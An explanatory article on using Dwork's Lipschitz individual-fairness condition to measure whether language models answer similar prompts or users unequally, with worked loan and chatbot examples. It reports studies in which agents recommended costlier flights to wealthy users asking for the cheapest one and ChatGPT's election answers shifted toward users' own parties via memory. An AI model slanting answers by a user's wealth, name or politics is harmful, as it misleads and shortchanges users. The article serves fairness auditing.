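# Dwork's Lipschitz Fairness Condition as a Measure of Unequal Responses to Similar Prompts in Language Models

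## The Lipschitz fairness condition

The Lipschitz fairness condition is a mathematical version of the old principle that like cases deserve like treatment. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel stated it for systems that sort people, such as lenders' scoring programs, college admissions procedures and advertising networks. It lets a system treat two people differently only as far as they differ in ways that matter for the task. The broader principle is called individual fairness, and the condition is still its canonical formulation, according to *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026). Chatbots raise the same issue because two people can type the same request and receive different answers.

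In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents with 32 invented users, all named Alex, who each said they had a meeting in Chicago. The agents chose from the same 200 flights, priced from $91 to $883. The users differed only in the background information that the agent could look up, including whether they were wealthy or in financial trouble. With Claude Opus 4.8, the flights recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average. This is not obviously unfair, because a wealthy traveller may prefer a better seat, and the researchers concede that the gap has no clear meaning for users' welfare. But they also had users ask for the cheapest flight, a request to which wealth seems irrelevant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones.

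Real users can get different answers too, though the gap may be much smaller. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes 160 people who sent the same election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts just before the US midterms. When ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, as rated by two AI judges (the results are preliminary). A $208 gap on a request for the cheapest flight looks clearly wrong, but a tenth of a standard deviation of political slant is much harder to judge. Calling either gap unfair requires deciding how much difference is too much, and for which pairs of users.

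### Why a response is a draw from a distribution

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the previous words. Given any text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A prompt is the text a user gives the model. The software writes a response by picking the next token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adding it to the text, and repeating.

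In one textbook example, the text so far is "so long and thanks for". The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, and the word after that is "the" with probability 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Continuing the multiplication through the last token gives the probability of a complete response. The probabilities of all complete responses make up the response distribution for that prompt, and the answer a user sees is a single draw from it.

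A difference between two users' answers proves little by itself, since either user might have received either answer. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the Princeton researchers sent each question four times per person, twice with memory on and twice with it off. This let them compare the effect of memory with the variation that occurs anyway.

Many models have a temperature setting that controls how freely the software samples. At zero, it should always take the most probable token, but in practice the answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. A provider's computers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sums.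 Some providers have also restricted the setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. A test at temperature zero would also describe a system that most users never use. A fair comparison of two users has to compare their response distributions, and two sampled texts are only weak evidence about those.

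### The definition

The original definition also compares distributions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011; usually dated 2012 in later work) starts from a set of individuals, V, and a set of possible outcomes, A. In the simplest case, A has two members, such as "approve" and "decline". The system is a randomised mapping M, which assigns each individual x a probability distribution over the outcomes, M(x). The system then draws x's actual outcome from M(x).

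Two distances complete the setup. The similarity metric d(x, y) is the distance between two individuals for the task at hand, and D is a distance between two probability distributions. The mapping M satisfies the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair x and y in V,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The Lipschitz condition requires that the outcome probabilities for two people differ by no more than the people themselves differ. The name comes from mathematics, where a Lipschitz function is one whose output cannot change too fast as its input changes. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) gives the general form, in which the difference between the people is multiplied by a constant L, and defines a model as individually fair if L is at most 1.

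Dwork and colleagues require only that d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is 0 between any person and themselves. Two different people may also be at distance 0 from each other, and the condition then requires their distributions to be identical.

Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a credit score of 650 or more and declines everyone below. Applicants at 649 and 650 are nearly indistinguishable, but their approval probabilities are 0 and 1, which is as far apart as two distributions can be. The condition rules out such a jump between similar applicants. Making M random lets the probability of approval rise gradually with the score instead. A lender would have to add this randomness on purpose, and applicants might well resent being approved or declined partly by chance, but a language model already has it through sampling.

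For D, Dwork and colleagues discuss two choices. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

Dtv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summing over all outcomes a in A.

The distance between the distributions P and Q runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they share no outcome. The metric d then needs the same scale, with distances near 0 for very similar people and near 1 for very dissimilar people.

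Their alternative, the relative log-ratio distance, looks at proportions, and takes the outcome for which the two probabilities differ by the largest factor:

D∞(P, Q) = the maximum, over all outcomes a in A, of log( max{ P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a) } ).

If this distance, calculated with natural logarithms, is at most d, no outcome can be more than e^d times as likely for one person as for the other. The distance has no upper limit, so d can be far above 1 for people who have little in common. The formula comes from differential privacy, which guarantees that the answer to a database query will barely change if one person's record is added or removed. Dwork and colleagues show that their fairness condition generalises differential privacy, with people in place of databases.

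### A loan example

Suppose two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, and the lender's system gives them approval chances of 0.70 and 0.65. The chances of "approve" differ by 0.05, and so do the chances of "decline" (0.30 and 0.35). Half the sum of the two differences is 0.05, which is below 0.1, so the pair passes.

If the second applicant's chance of approval is 0.50 instead, both differences are 0.20 and so is the total variation distance. The pair violates the condition, and its excess, the amount by which D exceeds d, is 0.10. With the first applicant's chance at 0.70, the second's must be at least 0.60 to satisfy the condition.

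The first pair fails if D is the log-ratio distance instead. The ratio of the approval chances, 0.70 to 0.65, has a logarithm of about 0.074, and the ratio of the chances of being declined, 0.35 to 0.30, has a logarithm of about 0.154. The distance is the larger of the two, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. The second applicant would need an approval chance of about 0.67 or more to pass. (For the second pair, the distance is about 0.511.) Neither result is a mistake, because a distance of 0.1 means something different on each scale, so whoever sets d has to know which D it will be compared with.

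The two measures differ much more when an outcome is rare. If the lender flags one applicant for a fraud investigation with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.001, and otherwise does nothing, the total variation distance is only 0.009. The log-ratio distance is about 2.3, because one applicant is ten times as likely to be investigated. A reasonable person could think that either the tenfold ratio or the difference of nine cases in a thousand matters more to the applicants.

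### Individuals and groups

A more familiar way to check a lender is to compare groups. One such test, statistical parity, holds when members of a protected group receive each outcome at the same rate as everyone else. Dwork and colleagues see some merit in it but argue that it is too weak to serve as a general notion of fairness. They give three examples in which parity holds but individuals are still treated blatantly unfairly.

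In one of these, the self-fulfilling prophecy, an organisation deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that it can later use their poor results to justify turning the group away. In a milder variant, without such a plan, a firm under a hiring audit interviews enough minority candidates but takes less care to invite the best of them. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, also object that parity permits careful selection in one group and random selection in the other, and that group statistics in general protect only the "average" member of a group.

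Suppose two groups each contain 100 loan applicants, of whom 50 are creditworthy. The lender approves the 50 creditworthy applicants in one group and 50 applicants at random in the other. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so parity holds. Yet a creditworthy applicant is certain to get a loan in the first group and has a probability of only 0.5 in the second. If the metric puts all creditworthy applicants in both groups at distance 0 from one another, this total variation distance of 0.5 is a large violation of the Lipschitz condition.

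The Lipschitz condition does not guarantee parity in return, unless the metric places the two groups close enough together.

### The metric and the objective

The result in that example depended entirely on the metric, and the condition can't be applied until someone supplies one. Each task needs its own metric. Two people may be similar as borrowers but very different as heart patients, and a user's wealth may be relevant to "find me a comfortable flight" but not to "find me the cheapest". Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to continual revision, and they imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would often provide it. They also acknowledge that justifying access to such a metric is among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* describes the need to specify a meaningful comparison as a recurring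 challenge for the field.

Even with a perfect metric, the condition limits the size of a difference in treatment but not its direction. Dwork and colleagues mention two advertisers who use the same metric of creditworthiness, one to reach people with poor credit and the other to reach people with good credit. Both can satisfy the condition. In the loan example, the pair with chances of 0.70 and 0.65 passes under total variation whichever of the two is the better borrower.

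There is also a trivial way to comply. If a system gives everyone the same distribution over outcomes, then D is 0 for every pair and the condition holds for every possible metric. A lender that declines all applicants is fair in this sense, and so is a chatbot that returns the same refusal to every prompt. Dwork and colleagues therefore pair the condition with an objective. They introduce a loss function L(x, a), the cost to the organisation of giving outcome a to individual x, and look for the mapping that solves this problem:

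minimise the average of L(x, a), over individuals x and outcomes a drawn from M(x), subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y.

With either choice of D this is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

For example, suppose a lender expects to gain 10 by lending to one applicant and lose 4 by lending to another, and the public metric puts them at distance 0.1. Without the condition, the lender would always approve the first applicant and never the second. Under the condition with total variation, their approval probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. The lender's best option is then to approve the first with certainty and the second with probability 0.9, for an expected gain of 10 − 3.6 = 6.4. If the expected loss on the second applicant were 40 instead, the best option would be to approve the first with probability 0.1 and never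 approve the second, for an expected gain of 1. D equals d in both cases, so comparing them does not show that in the second case the lender rarely approves a good borrower. Detecting this requires a separate measure of usefulness.

### Checking a system that already exists

Most of the 2011 paper is about how to build a fair classifier. In the closing discussion, Dwork and colleagues remark that one can also use the approach to certify that a classifier is fair or to detect that it is unfair. They add, crediting Boaz Barak, that this works even when the definition of fairness depends on data the classifier never had.

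This use suits a deployed chatbot. An outside tester cannot solve the optimisation problem again and install the solution, but can send prompts, collect enough responses to estimate each distribution, and compare the distance between the distributions with d, the distance between the prompts. The test does not require the loss function or knowledge of the model's internal workings.

Detecting unfairness is much easier than certifying fairness. One pair with D clearly above d is enough to show that a system violates the condition, but a certificate has to cover every pair in V. That might be feasible for a few thousand loan applicants, but not for a chatbot, because nobody can enumerate the prompts people might send it.

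The paper also shows that if a mapping satisfies the condition under either choice of D, it still does after someone processes its outcomes in any way that treats everyone's outcomes alike. So if a tester reduces each response to a simple category, such as "refused" or "answered", and finds a violation in the categories, the full responses must violate the condition too. The full responses can also violate the condition when the categories don't, since two sets of responses can have the same refusal rate and differ in everything else.

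Audits often use a looser version of the condition. As *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) describes them, a distance and a tolerance determine which pairs count as similar, and the auditor checks whether the predictions for those pairs are close. Most research has tried to improve the distance, while the tolerance has been under-specified or has varied with the method, which the paper identifies as a main cause of inconsistent evaluations. The original condition has no separate tolerance, because d(x, y) is itself the most that the two predictions may differ, but a similar choice must still be made in setting the scale of d. If a regulator halves every distance in the loan example, the applicants with chances of 0.70 and 0.65 differ by exactly the amount allowed.

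## What is compared when the condition is applied to a chatbot

Applying the condition to a chatbot requires deciding what x and y stand for. Dwork and colleagues define individuals as "the objects to be classified" and assume that V is a set of real people, setting aside the much larger set of all possible descriptions of people. A chatbot, however, receives only descriptions. One person can phrase a request in many ways, and each phrasing is a different input. Two strangers who type the same words into a chatbot that knows nothing about either of them provide the same input, and any difference between their answers is due to chance.

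### The prompt, the user and the person described

Suppose a recruiter pastes Emily Walsh's résumé into a chatbot and asks for a score out of 10 for an accounting job. A tester who treats the prompt as the individual would rephrase the request and check that the score barely changes. A tester who treats the user as the individual would send the same message from another recruiter's account, with different stored memories. A tester who treats the applicant as the individual would change only the name on the résumé. A chatbot can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. It might give nearly the same score however the request is worded and whichever recruiter sends it, but take off a point whenever the applicant's name sounds foreign.

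The metric d also depends on whether the condition compares applicants or recruiters. For two applicants, it should reflect how much their qualifications for the job differ. It should probably be 0 for two recruiters asking about Emily, since her qualifications don't depend on who is asking. Emily never sees the conversation, so she has little chance of noticing a violation.

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, call fairness towards the user "first-person" fairness. They contrast it with the "third-person" fairness of most earlier research, which concerns people an institution makes decisions about, such as loan applicants. Both matter for chatbots, but the researchers, who work at OpenAI, report that people use ChatGPT more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. If Emily uploads her own résumé and asks for improvements, she is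 both the user and the person described, so a test that changes her name changes the name of both.

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions while varying only the user profile in the model's memory. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to pick the emotion he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy, whoever the user is. The researchers dropped nine questions because human annotators thought the answer might reasonably depend on a person's background. Setting d = 0 between users is therefore defensible for the remaining questions, though many models' accuracy still changed with the profile. For another test, the researchers rewrote questions in the first person, so that a question about Alex's nerves before a presentation became a user's request for help with their own. They screened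 these questions in the same way, but it is less obvious that everyone should get the same advice about their own feelings.

Sometimes the individuals being compared are the questions, or the patients described in them, rather than the users. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies a Lipschitz constraint to medical exam questions and counts two questions as close if their patients have similar clinical features.

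### Writing the input as a triple

One condition can cover all of these tests if the input has three parts. Let x = (p, u, s), where

- p is the prompt;
- u is what the system holds about the user, such as a name, memories, custom instructions and earlier messages;
- s is the system settings, such as the model version, the temperature, whether memory is on, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the companies behind a chatbot place ahead of the conversation).

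M(p, u, s) is then the response distribution for that input, and the Lipschitz condition requires that, for every two inputs,

D(M(p, u, s), M(p′, u′, s′)) ≤ d((p, u, s), (p′, u′, s′)).

The triple has no separate element for a person the user describes, because the description is part of p, or part of u if it came in an earlier message.

Eloundou and colleagues use a simpler version with only a name and a prompt. When they gave the prompt "suggest 5 simple projects for ece" with the stored name Anthony, 95% of the responses were about electrical and computer engineering and 5% about early childhood education. With Ashley, the split was roughly even. The prompt and settings were the same, so whether this is a violation depends on the distance d between the two values of u. If a first name should make no difference here, d is 0 and the responses violate the condition, because the total variation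 distance between the two topic distributions is more than 0.4.

The comparison needs to treat the settings separately from the user's message because the effect of a fact can depend on where it appears. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which demographic group their audience belonged to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The responses differed systematically with the placement. System prompts also come in layers. The model's developer writes one, the company that builds an app on the model adds another, and often nobody can see all of them.

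An assistant's instructions can also determine how much user information affects its answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes cautious instructions not to force unrelated memories into an answer and more aggressive instructions to use memories proactively. Two users could receive nearly identical answers under the cautious instructions and very different ones under the aggressive instructions, even if the prompt and the system's information about each user stayed the same.

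The usual tests each change one part of the triple:

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Who or what is the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | Wording of p | Meaning of p; u and s | The prompt |
| Changing the name on a résumé | One detail in p | Rest of p; u and s | The person described |
| Changing the stored profile, as Fang and colleagues did | u | p and s | The user |
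| Switching memory on or off | s | p and u | Nobody: the test compares two versions of the system |

The distance d still has to suit the task. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unclear what similarity metric could reasonably apply across all the populations and uses of a general-purpose model. A tester can avoid part of this problem by applying the condition to one task at a time, such as scoring résumés, but the result will provide little information about other tasks.

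### Why test the whole system

Testing only the language model lets researchers control everything it receives. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), for example, used a fixed version of GPT-4 with a temperature of 0.2 and a limit of 300 tokens per response. Its results may not carry over to a product with different settings.

In a deployed chatbot, other software may search stored memories about the user, choose which of several models will respond, and block some prompts or responses. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied bad cases from a large commercial assistant and report in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that assistants often add irrelevant memories to the model's input. The template in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has room for the top 20 memories by similarity, presumably similarity to the request, so rewording a request could change which memories the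 model sees. To capture this, u has to include everything stored about the user, and M has to include the memory search.

A system can violate the condition even when each of its components satisfies it, so testing the components separately is not enough. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove this with an example in which advertisers compete for a single space on a web page. Suppose a grocer and an employer can each bid to show a user an advert, and the grocer wins if both bid. Two users are equally qualified for the job, so their distance is 0 for the employer, who always bids for both. As grocery customers they are at distance 0.5, and the grocer bids for one with probability 0.8 and for the other with probability 0.3. Each advertiser satisfies the condition, but the users see the job advert with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, a difference of 0.5 when their distance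 under the employer's metric is 0.

More generally, if the employer bids for both users with probability q, and the grocer bids for them with probabilities a and b, their chances of seeing the job advert are (1 − a)q and (1 − b)q. These differ by q|a − b|, which is positive whenever q is positive and the grocer treats the two users differently. Dwork and Ilvento show that such failures are possible for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, whatever rule decides between competing bids.

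A filter in front of a chatbot can cause the same problem. Suppose two questions about painkiller doses deserve equally full medical answers, but the first looks slightly more like a request from someone planning to misuse the drug. The filter blocks the first question with probability 0.4 and never blocks the second, a difference its own risk metric allows. If the model would answer either question fully 90% of the time, the first user gets a full answer with probability 0.54 and the second with probability 0.9. The earlier result about processing outcomes doesn't rule this out, because it covers only processing that treats everyone's outcomes alike. That includes a filter that reads only the response, but may not include one that also reads the prompt or the user's profile.

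An unfair component doesn't prove that the system is unfair either. Dwork and Ilvento show that designers can combine seemingly unfair components into a fair system.

End-to-end testing compares what users receive, so it doesn't require reasoning about the parts of the system. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, accept that this would catch unfairness that separate tests miss, but point out that it gives designers little guidance about any particular part. It can also make a large difference look small. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 10% chance of getting a job, and once hired, their chances of promotion are 90% and 10%. Their overall chances of promotion are 9% and 1%, so a gap of 80 percentage points between employees becomes a gap of 8 points between applicants. If a chatbot rarely draws on memory, end-to-end testing could understate a large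 effect of memory in the same way. Comparing the responses that drew on memory separately, as well as all the responses together, would help reveal such an effect.

### Counterfactual fairness

Many tests of language models use the term "counterfactual fairness", which has a causal meaning and a much simpler one. The causal version comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision fair to a person if its probabilities would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, U the unobserved background factors, and Ŷ the decision. The requirement is that

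P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every possible value a′. To work out the right-hand side, a researcher infers the background factors from what is known about the person, sets A to a′, and recalculates everything that A influences, including the decision. This requires a causal model of what A influences.

In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but no more likely to drive aggressively or have accidents. The insurer never looks at race, yet the price is unfair because the same driver might have chosen another colour if they had been of another race.

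Counterfactual fairness and the Lipschitz condition can conflict when discrimination has already affected someone's circumstances. Suppose a qualified loan applicant is unemployed because of an employer's racial prejudice, and is therefore more likely to default. Counterfactual fairness forbids the lender from using this higher risk, since the applicant would have had a job as a member of another race. The Lipschitz condition permits it if the metric d is based on how likely people are to repay. A regulator could remove the conflict by choosing a metric that puts the applicant at distance 0 from an equally qualified person with a job. Kusner and colleagues regard this freedom to choose the metric as both a strength and a weakness of individual fairness.

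It is hard to see how anyone could build the causal model for a chatbot, because a user from another group might write differently, ask about different things and have different memories. Anthis and colleagues argue that a realistic counterfactual would involve more than a change in writing style or any other feature visible in the text.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, avoid the causal model by swapping words. They describe a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2% likely. Their version of fairness requires

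|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every copy x′ with a different identity word, where f is the classifier's score and ε is a tolerance. If f is the probability of the outcome "toxic", the left-hand side is the total variation distance. With ε = 0, this is the Lipschitz condition with d = 0 for the swapped pairs and d = 1 for all other pairs, which leaves the others unconstrained. With a larger tolerance, d is ε for the swapped pairs.

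In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019), Huang, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to text generated by GPT-2, an early language model. They changed one word in a prompt, such as "baker" to "accountant", and compared how positive the continuations were. They say their criterion also expresses individual fairness, treating sentences that differ only in the changed word as similar individuals. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the meaning of responses and fails a pair when the difference exceeds a threshold.

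Requiring equal scores is sometimes a mistake. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay", which internet users often mean as an insult, with "That's so straight". A moderation tool that scores these differently fails the word-swap test at ε = 0, but satisfies the Lipschitz condition if d is large enough for the pair. The researchers recommend excluding such pairs from the test, which amounts to choosing d by hand.

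### Group fairness and robustness

The earlier loan example had equal approval rates for two groups but a large violation between individuals. A chatbot can also satisfy the Lipschitz condition while giving two groups very different results. In an example from the 2011 paper, Dwork and colleagues imagine a group S that makes up 10% of a population. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 90 of the 100 people in S have poor credit, as do 90 of the other 900. Suppose also that the metric puts people with poor credit at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from everyone with good credit. A chatbot could recommend a worse loan to everyone with poor credit and still satisfy the condition, but 90% of S would get the worse recommendation, compared with 10% of everyone else.

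Dwork and colleagues also prove that if d is a metric in the full mathematical sense and never exceeds 1, the largest gap the condition allows under total variation is the Earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one group's distribution over individuals into the other's. Here 80% of S would have to move from poor credit to good credit, a distance of 1, so the largest gap is 0.8. If the regulator set the distance between poor and good credit at 0.25 instead, the gap could be at most 0.2.

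A model is robust to rewording if its answers stay the same when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. This is another case of d = 0 for chosen pairs, and Garg and colleagues borrowed their training methods from research on robustness. But robustness to rewording doesn't limit how much answers can differ between prompts with slightly different meanings. A chatbot that recommends a mortgage only to users with a credit score of at least 650, however they phrase the question, is perfectly robust to rewording. It still violates the Lipschitz condition, in the same way as the earlier lender with that cutoff.

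A chatbot that isn't robust may or may not disadvantage a particular group. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) treats a prompt as a random choice of wording that depends on the task and the user's group. Suppose a question has two common wordings, and the chatbot answers one correctly 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time. If two groups use both wordings equally often, each gets a correct answer 70% of the time. If one group uses the better wording 80% of the time and the other group only 20%, the rates are 82% and 58%. If d between the wordings is 0, the chatbot violates the condition in both cases, but one group does worse only in the second. Whether this happens in practice depends on how people write. Zhong and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts as if people of different races and genders had asked them, so their results depend on how well that model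 imitates real users.

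## Measuring how far two responses differ

For a lender with two possible outcomes, the total variation distance is the gap between two approval rates. A chatbot's outcome is a whole text, so the formula has to sum over every text the chatbot might write. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note that Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that users often request responses of 250 tokens. The number of possible texts of that length has more than 1,270 digits, so nobody could list all their probabilities. Even if the distance could be computed, it would be a poor score, because it is often close to 1 when the responses differ only trivially.

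### Why whole texts are the wrong unit

Consider a simplified chatbot that writes each response as a series of n independent choices between two tokens. For one prompt, both tokens always have probability 0.5. For a similar prompt, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The total variation distance for a single token is therefore 0.1. To see what happens over a long response, it helps to measure the overlap between the two distributions:

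ρ = Σ √(P(a)Q(a)), summing over the possible tokens a.

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.6) + √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.995.

For distributions over whole texts y, the total variation distance satisfies

1 − Dtv(P, Q) = Σ min{P(y), Q(y)} ≤ Σ √(P(y)Q(y)),

because the smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product. When the tokens are independent, the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the sum on the right becomes ρ multiplied by itself n times. Therefore

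Dtv(P, Q) ≥ 1 − ρ^n.

Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give this bound together with an upper one, √(1 − ρ^(2n)). The simplified chatbot also allows a direct calculation of the distance, which is well above the lower bound for short texts:

| Length in tokens | Lower bound, 1 − ρ^n | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
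| 10 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The same slight preference for one token gives a distance of 0.10 or 0.999, depending on the length of the response. The log-ratio distance is even worse. It grows by about 0.22 with every token and reaches 67 after 300 tokens.

Total variation over whole texts measures how easily the responses to two prompts can be told apart, whereas a fairness test needs to measure whether either user is worse off. If someone picks one of the prompts by tossing a coin and shows a reader the response, the reader's best possible chance of naming the prompt is (1 + Dtv)/2, a standard result that Avital and colleagues use. For 300 tokens, this chance is 96%. But a difference that reveals the prompt need not leave either user worse off. If a chatbot greets one user as "Ashley" and the other as "Anthony", the distance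 between its responses is 1, even if everything after the greeting is the same. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of two responses that both recommend targeted radiation therapy but in a different word order, which total variation treats as entirely different outcomes.

In real responses, each token depends on those before it, many are almost certain given the context, and a change in the prompt may affect only a few, so the distance can grow much more slowly than in the table. If the odds move only from 50/50 to 51/49, the distance after 1,000 tokens is about 0.25, and the lower bound needs roughly 100 times as many tokens to reach the same level as before. But whether or not tokens are independent, the distance can never fall as a response continues, because the longer response still contains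 the earlier tokens.

### Scoring one feature at a time

The remedy is to reduce each response to something that matters, such as whether the chatbot refused, and compare only that. This works because of the 2011 paper's result about processing outcomes, known as the post-processing property. If f is the function that turns a response into a scored feature, then

D(f(M(x)), f(M(y))) ≤ D(M(x), M(y))

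for both total variation and the log-ratio distance. For total variation, the reason is that putting several texts into one category lets positive and negative differences in their probabilities cancel, which can only reduce the sum.

One feature with a distance above d is therefore enough to prove a violation, but passing on a feature proves nothing about the others.

The choice of d becomes more important, however. If a regulator set d = 0.1 for whole texts, almost any two prompts with long responses might violate the condition, so the regulator would learn very little from a violation. Setting a separate distance for each feature makes more sense. For two users who ask the same medical question, d might be 0 for factual accuracy and 1 for whether the response includes the user's name, which leaves the greeting unrestricted. This departs from the original condition, which has one d for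 each pair, but it keeps harmless differences from counting as violations.

### The "ece" example

In the "suggest 5 simple projects for ece" example from Eloundou and colleagues, the scored feature is how ChatGPT interpreted "ece". The figure's labels run from education to engineering, and taking its percentages in the same order gives these distributions:

| Stored name | Early childhood education | Electrical and computer engineering |
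|---|---|---|
| Anthony | 5% | 95% |
| Ashley | 48% | 52% |

The two probabilities for education differ by 0.43, as do the two for engineering, so the total variation distance is ½ × (0.43 + 0.43) = 0.43. (If Ashley's percentages were the other way round, it would be 0.47.)

For the log-ratio distance, the education probabilities have a ratio of 0.48/0.05 = 9.6, whose natural logarithm is about 2.26. The engineering probabilities have a ratio of 0.95/0.52, or about 1.83, whose natural logarithm is about 0.60. The distance is the larger logarithm, about 2.26. With d = 0, the pair violates the condition under both measures.

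Measuring other features could miss the problem. If ChatGPT never refused either request and every list was accurate and polite, the distances for refusal, accuracy and politeness would all be 0. The only harm would be that Ashley, if she was an engineering student, had about an even chance of getting projects for the wrong subject.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in wording. When "5" was replaced with "some", the responses split 5% to 95% for both names, so both distances fell to 0. The distance for one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of the distance for another that looks almost the same.

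### Rare harms

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1% of its responses to one group of users and in 1% of its responses to another. As in the earlier fraud investigation example, the total variation distance is small, at 0.009, while the log-ratio distance is about 2.3. The total variation distance would satisfy the condition under almost any d above 0, yet if a million people in each group asked for advice, 1,000 in one group and 10,000 in the other would receive dangerous answers. The log-ratio distance would still be about 2.3 if both rates were ten times lower. It suits rare harms because their absolute rates are always close together, while the ratio shows how many times higher one group's risk is.

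A limit on the log-ratio distance also limits total variation. Dwork and colleagues show that

Dtv(P, Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−D∞(P, Q)).

If the log-ratio distance is at most 0.1, for example, total variation is at most about 0.095. But a small total variation doesn't guarantee a small log-ratio distance, as the medical example shows.

The log-ratio distance is as sensitive to rare outcomes that don't matter, such as an answer that includes a limerick, as it is to harmful ones, so a tester should decide beforehand which outcomes count as harms. It is also hard to estimate. In 100 responses, the chance of seeing no dangerous advice is about 90% if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 37% if it is 1%. A count of zero for one group makes the measured distance infinite, and zeros for both leave it undefined. Reliably detecting the difference between these two rates takes about 1,000 responses per group.

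### Features on a scale

Refusals and topics are categories, but a feature such as sentiment (how positive a text is) is usually a number. Total variation distance is a poor measure for numbers because it ignores how far apart they are. If every response to one prompt scores 0.70 for positivity and every response to another scores 0.71, the two distributions have no score in common, so the total variation distance is 1. The Earthmover distance is only 0.01, because that is how far all of the probability has to move.

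Huang and colleagues used this distance, also called Wasserstein-1, in 2019 to study GPT-2. They had the model continue "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times, did the same with "an accountant" in place of "a baker", and scored the results with Google's sentiment software. The continuations about bakers tended to be more positive, and the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13. The method still applies, but the number is only of historical interest because GPT-2 is very different from current models.

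For scores between 0 and 1, they calculate the distance as

W₁(P, Q) = the average, over all cutoffs τ from 0 to 1, of |P(S > τ) − Q(S > τ)|,

where S is the sentiment score. Each cutoff divides the responses into positive and not positive, and the formula takes the gap between the two prompts' shares of positive responses. A distance of 0.13 means that this gap averages 13 percentage points.

The formula also shows that the Earthmover distance between scores on a 0-to-1 scale can't exceed the total variation distance between the full texts. The gap at any one cutoff is the total variation distance for a feature with two categories, so by the post-processing property it can't exceed the distance between the full texts. The average gap over all cutoffs therefore can't exceed that distance either. If the Earthmover distance is greater than d, the pair violates the Lipschitz condition under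 total variation.

To summarise many comparisons, Huang and colleagues define "Average Individual Fairness" as

I.F. = 2 / (M|A|(|A| − 1)) × Σ W₁(P<sub>S</sub>(x), P<sub>S</sub>(x̃)).

M is the number of sentence templates, and |A| is the number of words the researchers put into each one, such as occupations. The sum covers every pair of sentences x and x̃ that come from the same template and differ only in that word. With 10 templates and 5 occupations, each template has 10 pairs, and the result is the average of 100 distances. A lower number is better. The formula has no d, so any difference in sentiment counts against the model, even when one of the occupations is more cheerful. A low average can also include a very unequal pair if most of the others are equal.

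### Which feature to score

The right feature depends on what could go wrong for the user:

| Scored feature | How to compare two prompts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Difference in refusal rates | Worse answers when the chatbot does answer |
| Sentiment | Earthmover distance between scores | False or useless advice in a friendly tone |
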